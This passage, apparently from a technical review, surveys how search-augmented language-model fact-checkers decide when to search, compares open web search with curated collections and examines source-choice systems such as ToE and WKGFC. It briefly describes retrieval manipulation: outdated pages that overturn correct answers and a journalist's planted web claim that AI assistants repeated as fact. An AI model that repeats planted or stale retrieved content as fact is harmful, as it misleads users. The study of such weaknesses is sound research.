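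The search costs also show how often the models searched. SAFE spent $2.93 on five searches for each of the 559 claims. At the same price per search, FIRE's $0.20 covered about 190 searches, so GPT-4o-mini settled at least two thirds of the claims from memory. GPT-4o, the stronger model, ran about one search per claim, the opposite of what we would expect if models searched to make up for missing knowledge.

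GPT-4o-mini's confidence came partly from its own written reasoning. When the researchers told it to output only its decision, its search costs rose from $0.20 to $0.59. On BingCheck, a benchmark of claims from a search assistant's answers, it went from settling most claims without searching to searching at least once for most of them. GPT-4o's search costs rose only from $0.60 to $0.68. The models' knowledge was the same in both versions, so the format instruction had changed their decisions to search. With the extra searches, GPT-4o-mini's F1 for false claims fell from 0.70 to 0.62 on BingCheck but rose from 0.53 to 0.57 on FELM-WK, a set of world-knowledge claims.

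Xie and colleagues also suspected that the model was answering too soon, so they made it search at least once or at least twice before giving a verdict. On a separate set of 631 claims, requiring at least one search nearly doubled the search cost, from $0.44 to $0.83, but left the F1 for false claims at 0.67. Requiring at least two lowered the F1 to 0.64. Telling the model to be open-minded and avoid overconfidence did not help either. They concluded that most of the claims were easy and that further results may have added noise.

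To see what the evidence contributed, they then took the search tool away completely. The F1 for true claims barely moved. For false claims it changed as follows:

| Benchmark | False claims | GPT-4o, with search → without | GPT-4o-mini, with search → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA | 56 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.59 → 0.49 |
| FELM-WK | 85 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.53 → 0.48 |
| BingCheck | 42 | 0.68 → 0.71 | 0.70 → 0.63 |

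GPT-4o did slightly better without search on two of the three benchmarks. This supports the idea that evidence adds little where a model is already right, but it also means that these benchmarks barely test search, since a verifier with an excellent search loop could get the same score as one with a poor loop. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones can probably judge even more of these claims from memory.

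The comparison has two other limits. First, it compares occasional searching with no searching, because FIRE seldom searched with GPT-4o-mini. Second, the researchers reduced all labels to true or false, and in the set of 631 claims and in BingCheck they left out the claims that annotators had marked "not supported". Those are the claims where a model without evidence has the most opportunity to accept something it should not, and models without search often have high false support rates.

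The researchers read 135 claims that the verifier got wrong. In 44 cases the benchmark was at fault, for instance because the "claim" was only a name, was too vague to check or was mislabeled. Another 15 claims were about disputed matters, such as how fortune cookies reached San Francisco. The verifier reasoned incorrectly in 26 cases, including one where it did not treat "Word-Cross Puzzle" and "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" as the same thing.

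The remaining 50 were failures of knowledge. Sixteen came from false internal knowledge, 30 from missing or inaccurate evidence, and four from claims that needed an expert. The 16 are fairly clear cases of under-search. The 30 probably include more such cases, because for some of these claims the model collected no evidence and reasoned its way to the wrong answer. For others, the search itself failed.

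### When searching lowers accuracy

FIRE's extra searches were mostly wasteful, but using tools can also make a model get questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer. Some of these asked about the future, some rested on a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and some lacked necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The right response was to abstain or to point out the problem.

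With search, the models' accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8% on average, while correct abstentions on the unanswerable ones fell from about 54% to 48%. The average cost per correct response doubled. Much of the fall in abstentions came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 61% to 28%. The other eight lost about 2.5 percentage points on average, so the harm was modest for most models. It still matters for a verifier, because "not enough information" is one of its verdicts and a page on roughly the right topic can lead the model to give a firmer one.

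The models searched more when their sources were poor, which mostly made up for the bad results, at least on answerable questions. With a noisy web collection in place of current Wikipedia, the cost per correct response was 3.6 times as high, but accuracy on those questions was only about one point lower. Telling the models that abstaining was acceptable cut the cost by about a quarter and raised correct abstentions from 50% to 60%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points.

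Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*. They first had each model solve school arithmetic problems without tools, and counted a problem as simple if the model got it right in at least half of eight attempts. When six leading models could choose to use tools, their accuracy fell from 93% to 86% on simple problems and rose from 16% to 46% on hard ones. Part of both changes may be an artefact, because the team sorted the problems by the same scores that served as the baseline. Some problems counted as simple through lucky successes and others as hard through unlucky failures, so a second run would have narrowed the gap between the two groups even without tools.

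The finding about when models use tools does not depend on that comparison. The six models called tools almost as often on simple problems (0.53 calls per problem) as on hard ones (0.58). In a finer analysis, the small model Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it nearly always solved without tools, and often made none on problems it almost never solved. These calls were for calculations rather than web searches, but the model faces the same decision about whether to use a tool, and here that decision depended little on whether it could solve the problem without one.

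### Measuring unnecessary and missing searches

To count over-searches and under-searches, researchers must find out what would have happened if the model had chosen differently. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this step by step for two models trained to search, R1-Searcher and Search-R1, on four sets of questions that each require several facts.

To measure over-search, the researchers cut the model's record off just before each search and told the model to answer that part of the question from its own knowledge. A search counted as unnecessary if this answer matched the one the model had given after searching. To measure under-search, they took each step in which the model had not searched and had GPT-4o answer the same part of the question. The step counted as a missing search if GPT-4o's answer differed from the model's.

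| Model | Unnecessary, as a share of steps with a search | Wrong, as a share of steps without a search |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher | 20.2% | 63% |
| Search-R1 | 27.7% | 34% |

The over-search test checks whether the answers with and without the search match, not whether they are correct, so a search that leaves a wrong answer unchanged counts as over-search. Even when the answer is right, the model may have been guessing, and a search that confirms a guess is not wasted. In the under-search column, some errors are reasoning mistakes that no search would have prevented, and GPT-4o can also be wrong. The percentages show that these models were often wrong when they relied on memory, but because the two columns have different denominators, they do not show that under-search was two or three times as common as over-search.

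Wu and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by training a smaller version of Search-R1 differently. Ordinary training has the model attempt each question several times and makes the attempts that end in a right answer more likely. Their version rewards a right answer only if the model also gave every piece of text in its search queries a probability of at least 0.4. Compared with the ordinary reward, over-search fell from 21.1% to 19.9% and under-search from 42.0% to 34.7%. The average share of exactly right answers over seven benchmarks rose from 30.9% to 34.4%.

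Most of the improvement was in steps without a search, but more than a third of those steps were still wrong. This may be because the reward measures how sure the model is of the query's wording, not whether it knows when it needs to search. An attempt with no searches does not have to pass the confidence test, so the training does not directly discourage guessing.

### Small models that guess

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, found that small models search less than large ones, even though they know less and so ought to search more. On HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-32B searched an average of 3.02 times per question and scored 60.3 for overlap with the right answer. Qwen3-1.7B, which is about a twentieth of its size, searched 1.72 times and scored 42.3.

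One question was about the birth country of the director of *The Great Silence*. The large model searched for the director, found Sergio Corbucci, and then searched for his birthplace, which is in Italy. The small model wrote that it needed to search but did not. It recalled the director as Sergio Leone, wavered, and then concluded that Corbucci sounded Spanish. Some searches were missing because small models often wrote search requests in a format that the program could not recognise.

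The usual way to improve a small model is to train it on a large model's successful runs. This raised the score only to 47.9, with 1.89 searches per question. The large model sometimes answers part of a question from memory, and a small model that copies this habit lacks the necessary knowledge. Liu and colleagues therefore kept only the training runs in which the large model had looked everything up, discarding those with phrases such as "I remember". After training on these runs, the small model searched 2.47 times per question and scored 57.6, close to the 58.2 of an untrained 32B model nearly five times its size. Even with the extra searches, it took about 3 seconds per question, compared with 10 for the 32B model.

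They also tested whether the small model could safely skip the searches it needed least. A separate program estimated from the model's internal activity how likely it was to know each answer, and the model then answered its most confident queries from memory:

| Share of queries answered from memory | Loss for Qwen3-32B | Loss for the trained Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | under 0.1 points | 1.9 points |
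| 5% | 0.3 points | 4.8 points |
| 10% | 0.6 points | 15.0 points |
| 20% | 5.2 points | 22.0 points |

Each question takes about 2.5 queries, so answering 5% of queries from memory can affect at most an eighth of the questions. A loss of 4.8 points therefore means the guesses led to wrong answers on a large share of the questions they affected. Liu and colleagues conclude that small models should always search.

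This result is consistent with the threshold rule. The experiment made the model answer a fixed share of queries from memory, however low its confidence, whereas a threshold would have sent the low-confidence queries to the search engine. When a model knows very little, *e*₀ is high for almost every query, so the formula recommends searching nearly every time. The large model could skip the search for a tenth of its queries at almost no loss, so always searching would waste some of its searches. The experiment also used Wikipedia, and the small model was instructed in the prompt to trust what it found, which would be risky on the open web.

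### Facts that have changed

Even a perfectly calibrated model can be wrong about a fact that changed after its training ended. In *Chevron* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that courts should defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024). A model whose training ended in 2023 was trained on four decades of text that treats *Chevron* as good law, so it will confidently mark as supported a claim that courts must defer to agencies in such cases.

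Calibration tests do not catch this, because they usually ask about facts that stay put. Meyer and colleagues exclude claims whose truth changes over time from the scope of their results. The threshold formula can take account of change, but it needs another number. Let *p* be the model's confidence that the claim was true when its training ended, and *q* the chance that the fact has changed since. The chance that the claim is still true is *p*(1 − *q*), so the chance of wrongly accepting it is

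*e*₀ = 1 − *p*(1 − *q*).

With *p* at 0.99 and *q* at 0.10, *e*₀ is about 0.11, well above the earlier example's threshold of 0.06 for searching. At that threshold, the model should search whenever *q* is above 0.06, even if it is completely certain of what it learned. The designer can estimate *q* from the type of claim. It is close to zero for the date of a battle and high for the name of a company's chief executive.

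Claims that can go out of date are hard to recognise, since many contain no word like "current" or "latest". *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes a model that gave health advice based on outdated and less protective thresholds, with no sign of doubt. Drug labels also change, and *Retrieved but Not Read* includes clauses from them among its 225 changed facts. A rule that sends all medical and legal claims to search is crude, but it does not rely on the model identifying which facts may have changed.

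A model that misses such a change can answer very poorly. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on 115 questions about law newer than their training data. Answering from memory, ChatGPT 5.1 scored between 0.18 and 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 for legal reasoning and for applying the right version of the law. Across the measures, the models scored from 0.25 to 0.67 with web search and from 0.78 to 0.88 with a curated collection of laws.

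Searching can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A model trained in 2026 may know that *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*, search anyway, and find a page from 2015 that states the old rule. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that outdated pages can overturn answers that models give correctly without retrieval. Changing only the date on a page had a modest effect on the models' answers. Stating in the text when the information stopped being valid had a much larger effect, but a page written before the information became outdated cannot include that statement.

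## The open web and trusted local collections

Where the verifier looks can affect whether it finds the current law or a page from 2015. In *open web search*, it uses a search engine to find pages on the public internet, which nobody has vetted beforehand. A *local collection* is a fixed set of documents that the operator has chosen and stored, such as a newspaper's archive, a hospital's treatment guidelines or a court's judgments.

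| | Open web search | Local collection |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | very wide, including recent and obscure subjects | only what the operator has collected |
| Currency | new pages appear quickly, but old ones stay up | as current as the last update |
| Vetting | none before the search | before a document goes in |
| Reproducibility | results change with the pages and their ranking | the same search returns the same passages until the operator changes something |
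| Privacy | queries go to outside companies | queries can stay on the operator's machines |
| Cost | a small fee per search | almost nothing per search, but expensive to build and maintain |

Reproducibility helps an operator work out why a verdict has changed. With the open web, the operator cannot easily tell whether the model behaved differently or the search engine returned different pages. Privacy matters to a newspaper checking an unpublished allegation, since a web query reveals the allegation to the search company. Using a local collection keeps the allegation private only if the language model also runs on the newspaper's own machines, because otherwise the allegation still goes to the model's provider.

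Many verifiers search a filtered version of the web. In OpenFC, Wang and colleagues drop search results that are undated or later than the claim's cutoff date, and they block professional fact-checking sites so that the model cannot copy a published verdict. The date rule probably also removes many reference pages, since these often have no date. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, went further and accepted results only from 1,397 Japanese internet domains belonging to public bodies, universities, newspapers, companies and other organisations that some outside institution had already vetted. This vetting covers only the publishers, so nobody has read the individual pages before the search returns them.

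### Three meanings of "local"

People use the word "local" for three arrangements that offer different guarantees.

*Vetted documents* are a local collection in the sense above. Someone accountable chose each document, and the operator can say who and when.

A *stored snapshot* of the web is a copy of many pages as they were on some date. The InFact verifier used one, and QuanTemp++, a benchmark of numerical claims, comes with about 165,700 stored pieces of evidence. A snapshot makes results repeatable and can keep queries private, but the copied pages are no more reliable than the originals and don't include later corrections.

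*Locally run search software* is installed on the operator's machine but sends its queries to public search engines. Its evidence comes from the open web, so it hasn't been vetted like a chosen collection and can change over time, unlike a snapshot.

### FactSearch

*FactSearch* (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026) describes a verifier built on software of this last kind. A model splits an answer into atomic claims and writes two queries for each. SearXNG, a program the operator hosts, sends the queries to five public search engines, including Brave and DuckDuckGo, and collects the snippets. The model reads the snippets and labels each claim factual or not factual. For example, when an answer stated that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn, FactSearch marked the claim as not factual and listed the pages it had used. The system is a fixed pipeline because both queries are written in advance, though Fang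 and Mackenzie call it agentic.

Hosting the software lets the operator choose the search engines and avoid search fees. Checking a response with five claims costs about $0.018 in model calls. The evidence can still change, and Fang and Mackenzie expect results to vary over time even if the pipeline and the model stay the same. The queries also go to five outside companies, so the claims do not stay private.

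The test used 50 question-and-answer pairs from *FacTool* (2023), an older verifier that also writes two queries per claim but sends them to Google. A response counts as factual only if all its claims do. Precision and recall in this table refer to the label "factual":

| | FacTool, GPT-4 | FactSearch, GPT-4 | FactSearch, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims: accuracy | 84.1% | 91.1% | 92.7% |
| Claims: precision | 93.2% | 93.3% | 97.2% |
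| Claims: recall | 85.3% | 95.5% | 94.9% |
| Responses: accuracy | 78.0% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Responses: precision | 87.5% | 76.9% | 75.0% |
| Responses: recall | 60.9% | 76.9% | 82.7% |

FactSearch recognised many more of the true claims than FacTool did. The choice of search engines may not be the reason, because Fang and Mackenzie took FacTool's scores from the 2023 paper, and the web has changed since then.

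For whole responses, precision fell by more than ten points while recall rose, so FactSearch must have passed more responses that contained a false claim. FacTool passed 2 of the 27 such responses, or 7%, and the percentages for FactSearch with GPT-4 imply a rate of about 18%. Fang and Mackenzie attribute the drop in precision to caution. FactSearch has no label for conflicting evidence, and when Wikipedia, news sites and academic databases disagreed, it marked the claim as not factual, which they consider the safer error. This explanation does not fit the rise in recall, because a verifier that rejects more claims should pass fewer responses, which would lower its recall.

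A likelier explanation is that FacTool's errors partly cancelled out. For example, a response might contain three true claims and one false claim that the verifier misses. FacTool accepted 85.3% of true claims, so if its errors are independent, it has a 38% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one of the three and so rejecting the response by accident. For FactSearch the chance is 13%. If a verifier gets better at accepting true claims but not at catching false ones, more bad responses will therefore pass.

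### Two earlier comparisons

When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the usual models, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared open web search with a stored copy of English Wikipedia from November 2023 in *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*. The claims they tested came from PolitiFact, a US site that rates statements by politicians and viral posts. GPT-3.5 wrote the queries, and another model call summarised the results. The macro-F1 was 60.3% with DuckDuckGo searches that excluded PolitiFact's own pages, and 49.9% with the Wikipedia copy.

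Tian and colleagues concluded that the open web was the better source for such claims. But GPT-3.5 scored 59.3% without searching, and scores varied by several points between runs, so the web made little difference for this model and the Wikipedia store probably lowered its score. GPT-4 gained more from the web, rising from 58.9% without search to 66.9% using web search with PolitiFact blocked. On FEVER-v2, whose claims come from Wikipedia, web search did not help either model. The experiment shows that an encyclopedia is a poor source for checking recent statements by US politicians, but we can't conclude much from it about a collection chosen for that purpose.

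DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with such a collection in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They tested 15 models on about 6,000 PolitiFact claims. Built-in web search brought moderate gains, but giving the models summaries from a store of 24,451 PolitiFact articles raised macro-F1 by 233% on average. The best models reached about 0.9, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for standard models without retrieval.

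However, the store held PolitiFact's articles on the claims in the test, and each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could succeed by finding the right article and copying the label. That ability is useful for claims that people keep repeating after someone has checked them, but the test reveals little about how well a model would handle new ones. Most real archives fall between the store Tian and colleagues used, which covered too few of their claims, and the one DeVerna and colleagues used, which covered practically all of theirs.

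### An Icelandic service with both kinds of source

In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested the existing archive of Evrópuvefur, an independent, government-funded service at the University of Iceland that answers questions about the European Union. The team was preparing to relaunch the service before the referendum of 29 August 2026 on whether Iceland should resume talks about joining the EU.

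Researchers used language models to write 287 questions that covered the public debate, and Google's Gemini answered each question in two modes. In curated mode, it received articles from an archive of about 670, which experts had written and editors had approved between 2011 and 2013. In web mode, it ran its own searches, with a prompt that listed trusted sites to prefer over blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites.

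Five reviewers, all social science students with a background in European affairs, made 551 evaluations of 449 answers. They judged each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it was accurate and whether an editor could publish it with minor changes. They could also flag any source the answer cited.

The web mode answered far more questions than the curated mode. Reviewers found the question answered in 91.5% of evaluations of web answers and 48.5% of evaluations of curated ones. Of the 179 questions they saw in both modes, the web mode alone answered 82 and the curated mode alone answered 8. An archive that ends in 2013 cannot cover the events of 2026, and in 87% of the curated failures the model wrote that the archive did not contain enough information.

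Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they read (35%) and in 16 of the 262 curated answers (6%). The two rates measure different problems, so they cannot be used to compare how reliable the sources were. Reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but they could flag an archive article only as outdated, even if it was biased. The study therefore did not measure how often the archive's articles were unreliable.

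The 35% figure is still informative about the web mode. Reviewers flagged web pages 110 times, 87 of them for untrustworthiness. In their comments, they objected most often to partisan outlets, opinion pieces and second-hand reports of sources the model could have cited directly. The flags covered about a tenth of the 1,088 citations, so a typical flagged answer also cited several pages that nobody objected to. Most flags reflect one person's judgement, and two reviewers each flagged a source in only six answers.

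Bad sources were hard to notice from the answers alone. Web answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as often as the others (90% against 93%) and read about as well. But reviewers judged 47% of them publishable, against 81% of the others, so an editor's overall impression partly reflected the problem.

The comparison between the modes changes when we leave out the unanswered questions:

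| Share of evaluations that passed | Curated, all | Web, all | Curated, answered only | Web, answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factually accurate | 71.0% | 80.7% | 89% | 85% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 85.4% | 78.9% | 92% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% | 87% | 72% |

A reply that only reports missing material tends to fail several criteria at once, which lowers the curated mode's overall scores. Among answered questions, the curated mode scored higher on publishability and language, and on the relevance of its sources (78% against 65%). The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. But the two "answered only" columns cover different questions. The curated mode could answer only questions about topics the archive's authors had covered, which were probably more settled, so the table does not show that it would outperform the web on the same questions.

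### A list of trusted sites in the prompt

The web mode cited many weak sources even though its prompt listed trusted ones. To measure the list's effect, Einarsson and colleagues ran the 287 questions twice more, once with the full prompt and once without its section on choosing sources. Listed sites received 21% of 1,183 citations with the list and 12% of 1,330 without it.

This test measured adherence to the list, and a site that is not on it can still be reliable. The list omitted RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. It included the Irish site of the European Movement, although a reviewer flagged an article from the European Movement as not neutral.

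The test also showed how unstable web citations can be. The service never cited RÚV in its 287 web answers, but in the test the model cited it 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The service and the test used the same model, questions and search tool, and nearly the same prompt. The test ran a few days apart from the original answers and required the model to return its citations in a fixed format. The team could not tell which of these differences mattered.

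General warnings about sources do not seem to work well either. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested three prompts that told models to scrutinise their sources, one of which named the exact statistical checks to make. Every model that became less trusting of fabricated evidence also became less trusting of valid evidence. An operator who wants evidence only from certain sites should therefore use a program to discard other results, as Niwa and colleagues did, rather than rely on the model to follow a request.

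### From answering questions to checking claims

The Icelandic service answered questions and did not judge claims, so its percentages do not transfer directly to a verifier. The team deliberately favoured questions that require reasoning, such as comparisons with Norway, and these may need evidence from several articles. An atomic claim, such as that Iceland suspended its accession talks in 2013, may need only one sentence of evidence. An archive could therefore settle a larger share of atomic claims about its subject than of such questions.

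When the curated mode reported that it lacked the material, reviewers marked the question as unanswered, but for a verifier the same response is a correct abstention. The curated mode would score much higher under a measure that gives credit for abstaining, although a verifier that abstains on half its claims is still of limited use.

Weak web sources are also a problem for a verifier, and may be a worse one, because a reader can notice a one-sided argument in a full answer but not in a verdict of "supported". But a weak source does not always make a verdict wrong, because whether a source is good enough depends on the claim. One reviewer flagged a page when the model used it for facts, but accepted the same page as evidence of what people were saying in the debate. The study did not compare verdicts with known labels, so its results don't provide a false support rate for either mode.

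### What "nothing found" means

A verifier often searches a collection and finds no evidence for a claim. Whether this counts against the claim depends on how likely the collection was to contain such evidence if the claim were true.

Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true before the search, and let *k* be the coverage, meaning the probability that the collection holds a record of the claim if it is true. Suppose also that the collection never holds a record of a false claim, and that the search finds every record there is. A true claim then produces a failed search with probability 1 − *k*, and a false one always does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the claim is true after a failed search is

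*p*(1 − *k*) / (*p*(1 − *k*) + 1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.5 and coverage of 0.95, this is 0.025/0.525, or about 5%. The same failed search leaves very different probabilities in other cases:

| Coverage | Claim 50% likely beforehand | Claim 90% likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 31% |
| 0.80 | 17% | 64% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 82% |
| 0 | 50% | 90% |

Iceland's parliament approved the referendum on 28 May 2026. A complete record of its votes would include this decision, so a verifier that searched the record and found nothing would have good reason to reject the claim. Evrópuvefur's archive ends in 2013 and cannot include the decision, so a failed search there should not change the probability that the claim is true.

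Real searches also miss records that are in the collection. In *SciFact-Open*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022) searched 500,000 scientific abstracts, and the top 50 results for each claim included 187 of 209 known pieces of evidence, or 89%. With a search this good, a collection with a coverage of 0.95 has an effective coverage of 0.95 × 0.89, or about 0.85. A failed search then lowers the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 13%, rather than to 5%. Rewording the query can recover some of the missed records, but no number of failed searches in that collection can lower the probability below 5%. With a coverage of 0.5, the limit is 33%, and the verifier has to search elsewhere to learn more.

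An operator who has measured how completely a register covers a type of claim could reasonably let the verifier return "refuted" when a thorough search finds nothing. Without that measurement, the verifier should return "not enough information".

The calculation is much harder to use on the open web, because nobody knows the coverage for most claims. It is high for an earthquake in a capital city and low for a village council's decision. False claims also leave records, because people publish them. Web searches seldom return nothing. Niwa and colleagues collected an average of 9.4 pages for each of 1,913 claims from chatbot answers, and only two claims had none. Annotators still labelled 29% of the claims "not enough information" because the pages did not settle them. That label also depends on how the team searched. They ran one query per claim, looked at the first 30 results, and excluded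 PDF files, a format in which governments publish many of their statistics.

The scientific claims in SciFact show how a failed search can mislead. Wadden and colleagues took each claim from a sentence in which one scientific article cites another. Annotators then read only the abstracts of the cited articles, just one abstract for 1,278 of the 1,409 claims. They labelled 516 claims "NoInfo" because they found no evidence either way in the abstracts. The evidence might well have been in the full text of the same articles. Scientists had cited those articles for the original statements, so many of these claims are probably true.

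A verifier that treated "NoInfo" as a sign of falsehood would get those claims wrong. One that found good evidence on the open web might correctly answer "supported" and still be marked wrong, because the label describes the cited abstracts. Wang and colleagues therefore excluded all "NoInfo" claims when they trained and tested their open web verifier on SciFact.

SciFact-Open used 279 of the same claims but enlarged the collection of abstracts about a hundredfold. The verifiers of the time became less accurate on the larger collection, but annotators found 251 new pairs of a claim and an abstract with evidence about it, in addition to the 209 already known. Just 14 claims accounted for half of the new evidence, and most claims gained none. The claim that obesity is partly genetic had 19 relevant abstracts, while a claim about mice with one particular tumour mutation had none. A single coverage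 figure for a whole collection can therefore be misleading, because a failed search is much more informative for a heavily studied subject than for an obscure one.

### Does a trusted collection make a verdict trustworthy?

One argument for using a trusted local collection is that we can trust the verdict because it rests only on documents that experts have vetted. This argument has some merit. Einarsson and colleagues recount how a journalist put a fabricated claim on a personal web page and mainstream AI assistants repeated it as fact within a day. The same trick would fail against a verifier that reads only a closed archive.

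But answers drawn from good documents can still be wrong. In the Icelandic study, reviewers judged 89% of the curated answers accurate when the archive covered the question. The other 11% failed even though an editor had approved every source. Some of these failures may be due to the reviewers' judgment, since two reviewers reading the same answer agreed on its accuracy only about three quarters of the time. Others could have occurred because the articles were out of date or the model misread them.

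Vetting also cannot show what a collection leaves out. In the original SciFact, no claim had evidence both for and against it. In the larger collection, 81 claims had at least two abstracts with evidence, and for 16 of them the abstracts disagreed. For example, on the claim that weight-loss surgery harms mental health, one abstract linked the surgery to more self-harm and mental disorders, while another reported fewer depressive symptoms and better self-esteem. Both studies may be sound, but a model searching a collection with only one of them would reach a confident verdict, and a check of that document would find nothing wrong.

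A reliable document can also be about something slightly different from the claim. Annotators compared 206 claim-evidence pairs from SciFact-Open and found that in 44% of them the evidence was narrower or broader than the claim, or about a related subject. One abstract supporting the claim that teaching hospitals provide better care covered only women with gynaecological cancer. The benchmark's rules count this as support for the general claim, but the abstract doesn't show that teaching hospitals provide better care for patients with other conditions.

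A publisher can be trustworthy about some things and not others. The list that Niwa and colleagues used includes the websites of more than a thousand companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, which are good sources for what a product costs but poor ones for whether it works. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) handles this with a prompt under which the content of the evidence determines the verdict, and the rating of the source only helps the model decide whether to search again. If all the evidence comes from poorly rated sites, the model should look for more before giving a verdict.

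A trusted collection therefore protects a verifier against only one kind of error, and only if the verifier consults it. For several of the Icelandic web answers, reviewers noted that Evrópuvefur's own archive had a better article than the page the model had cited, for instance on the conditions for joining the euro. The team had kept the archive off the list of trusted sites to test the rest of the web, and now suggests adding it.

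## Choosing a source and judging what it returns

A verifier that can search both an archive and the web needs a rule for choosing which to use. Of three recent systems, one trains a program to choose, one searches its sources in a fixed order of preference, and one lets the operator decide which sources are available.

### A learned choice among eight actions

In *ToE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to choose the next source. At each step, the network picks one of eight actions: searching the general web, Wikipedia, the preprint server arXiv, social media, Reddit or fact-checking sites such as PolitiFact, searching for evidence against the claim, or stopping. They included the search for counter-evidence because a query worded like the claim tends to return pages that repeat it.

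The network's input is 29 numbers rather than text. They describe the claim (its subject, whether it concerns a recent event) and the search so far (how many passages support or contradict the claim, which sources it has tried, whether it has found an authoritative one). A language model then writes the query. If the evidence is still weak after the search, another model call splits the claim into two to four smaller ones, and each gets its own search.

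In training, each search earns a reward of roughly

Δ*reliability* + 0.5 × |Δ*veracity*| + bonuses − 0.01.

The system estimates *veracity*, the probability that the claim is true, and *reliability*, how strongly the evidence supports that judgement. A search that raises reliability from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers veracity from 0.5 to 0.3 earns 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.29. The bonuses are for new evidence, authoritative sources and high reliability, and the 0.01 penalty discourages pointless searches.

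This reward does not depend on whether the verdict is right. Both estimates come from a second network trained to imitate a language model's scores, so a convincing false page can receive as high a reward as a true one.

To see which sources mattered, the team removed groups of actions. The published percentages fit the team's set of 30 hand-collected claims, so they can be turned back into counts:

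| Actions available | All 30 claims | 12 true | 12 false | 6 uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 24 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| Without arXiv | 22 | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| Without the counter-evidence search | 19 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Without social media and Reddit | 19 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Without Wikipedia and fact-checking sites | 17 | 6 | 9 | 2 |

Without the counter-evidence search, ToE recognised six false claims instead of nine. The search is meant to have this effect, but the difference is only three claims. The largest loss came from removing Wikipedia and the fact-checking sites together, so we can't tell which of the two mattered.

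The network's choices looked sensible. It used arXiv most for scientific claims (26% of actions) and fact-checking sites most for political ones (36%). But a hand-written rule based on the claim's subject and recency determined the sources for the first eight claims in training, so some of this pattern may come from the rule.

Larger tests used samples of 50 claims from each of four datasets. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, ToE was the most accurate of eight methods on every dataset, with accuracy of 60% to 72%. An older method called TELLER was more accurate than ToE on two of the datasets when both used the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

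### A knowledge graph first, then the web

Gong, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking*, built a verifier called WKGFC that starts with a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as triples of subject, relation and object. WKGFC uses Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia.

A graph suits claims that link several facts, such as the Acme claim. If Wikidata had entries for the people and places involved, the verifier could start at Acme and follow "founded by" to Mira, "place of birth" to Alder and "country" to France, without guessing the wording of any page. Real entries have many relations, so at each hop a language model keeps only the four that look most relevant.

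The model then decides whether the facts it has collected are enough. If they aren't, it can follow the graph one hop further or write a web query for the missing part. The system filters out web passages that don't bear on the claim, turns the rest into triples and adds them to the graph. It treats facts from Wikidata as more precise than facts from the web, which is debatable because anyone can edit Wikidata.

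Gong and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on true claims and the accuracy on false ones. Over seven datasets, WKGFC averaged 74.3% and FIRE 68.9%. The paper reports two scores for WKGFC on each of two datasets. On one of them, a set of political claims called LIAR-New, WKGFC scored 81.3% in the main comparison but 70.8% in the test of the system's parts, which is below FIRE's 72.8%. Using the lower score for both datasets, WKGFC's average over the seven is 72.4%.

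The test of the parts gives these results:

| Version | FEVER | HoVer | LIAR-New | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 72.3% | 56.3% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Web only | 79.6% | 66.2% | 68.9% | 72.4% |
| Graph and web, fixed procedure | 85.4% | 66.6% | 69.0% | 69.4% |
| Graph and web, model chooses | 89.1% | 67.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% |
| The same, with an improved prompt | 91.9% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 73.2% |

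The graph helped most on FEVER, whose claims come from Wikipedia. On AVeriTeC, whose claims come from fact-checkers, adding the graph to web search lowered accuracy by three points, and the complete system scored less than a point above web search alone. No version lets the model control web search without a graph, so the table can't show whether starting with the graph is worthwhile for such claims.

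The errors also differ between FEVER and AVeriTeC. In 65% of its errors on FEVER, WKGFC had given a verdict from the first set of graph facts without searching further. On AVeriTeC, only 15% of errors were of this kind, while in 75% the model had requested a web search because the graph did not contain enough evidence. A model that prefers one source may therefore rely on it too soon, or the source may contain too little evidence.

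### Tiers that the operator opens

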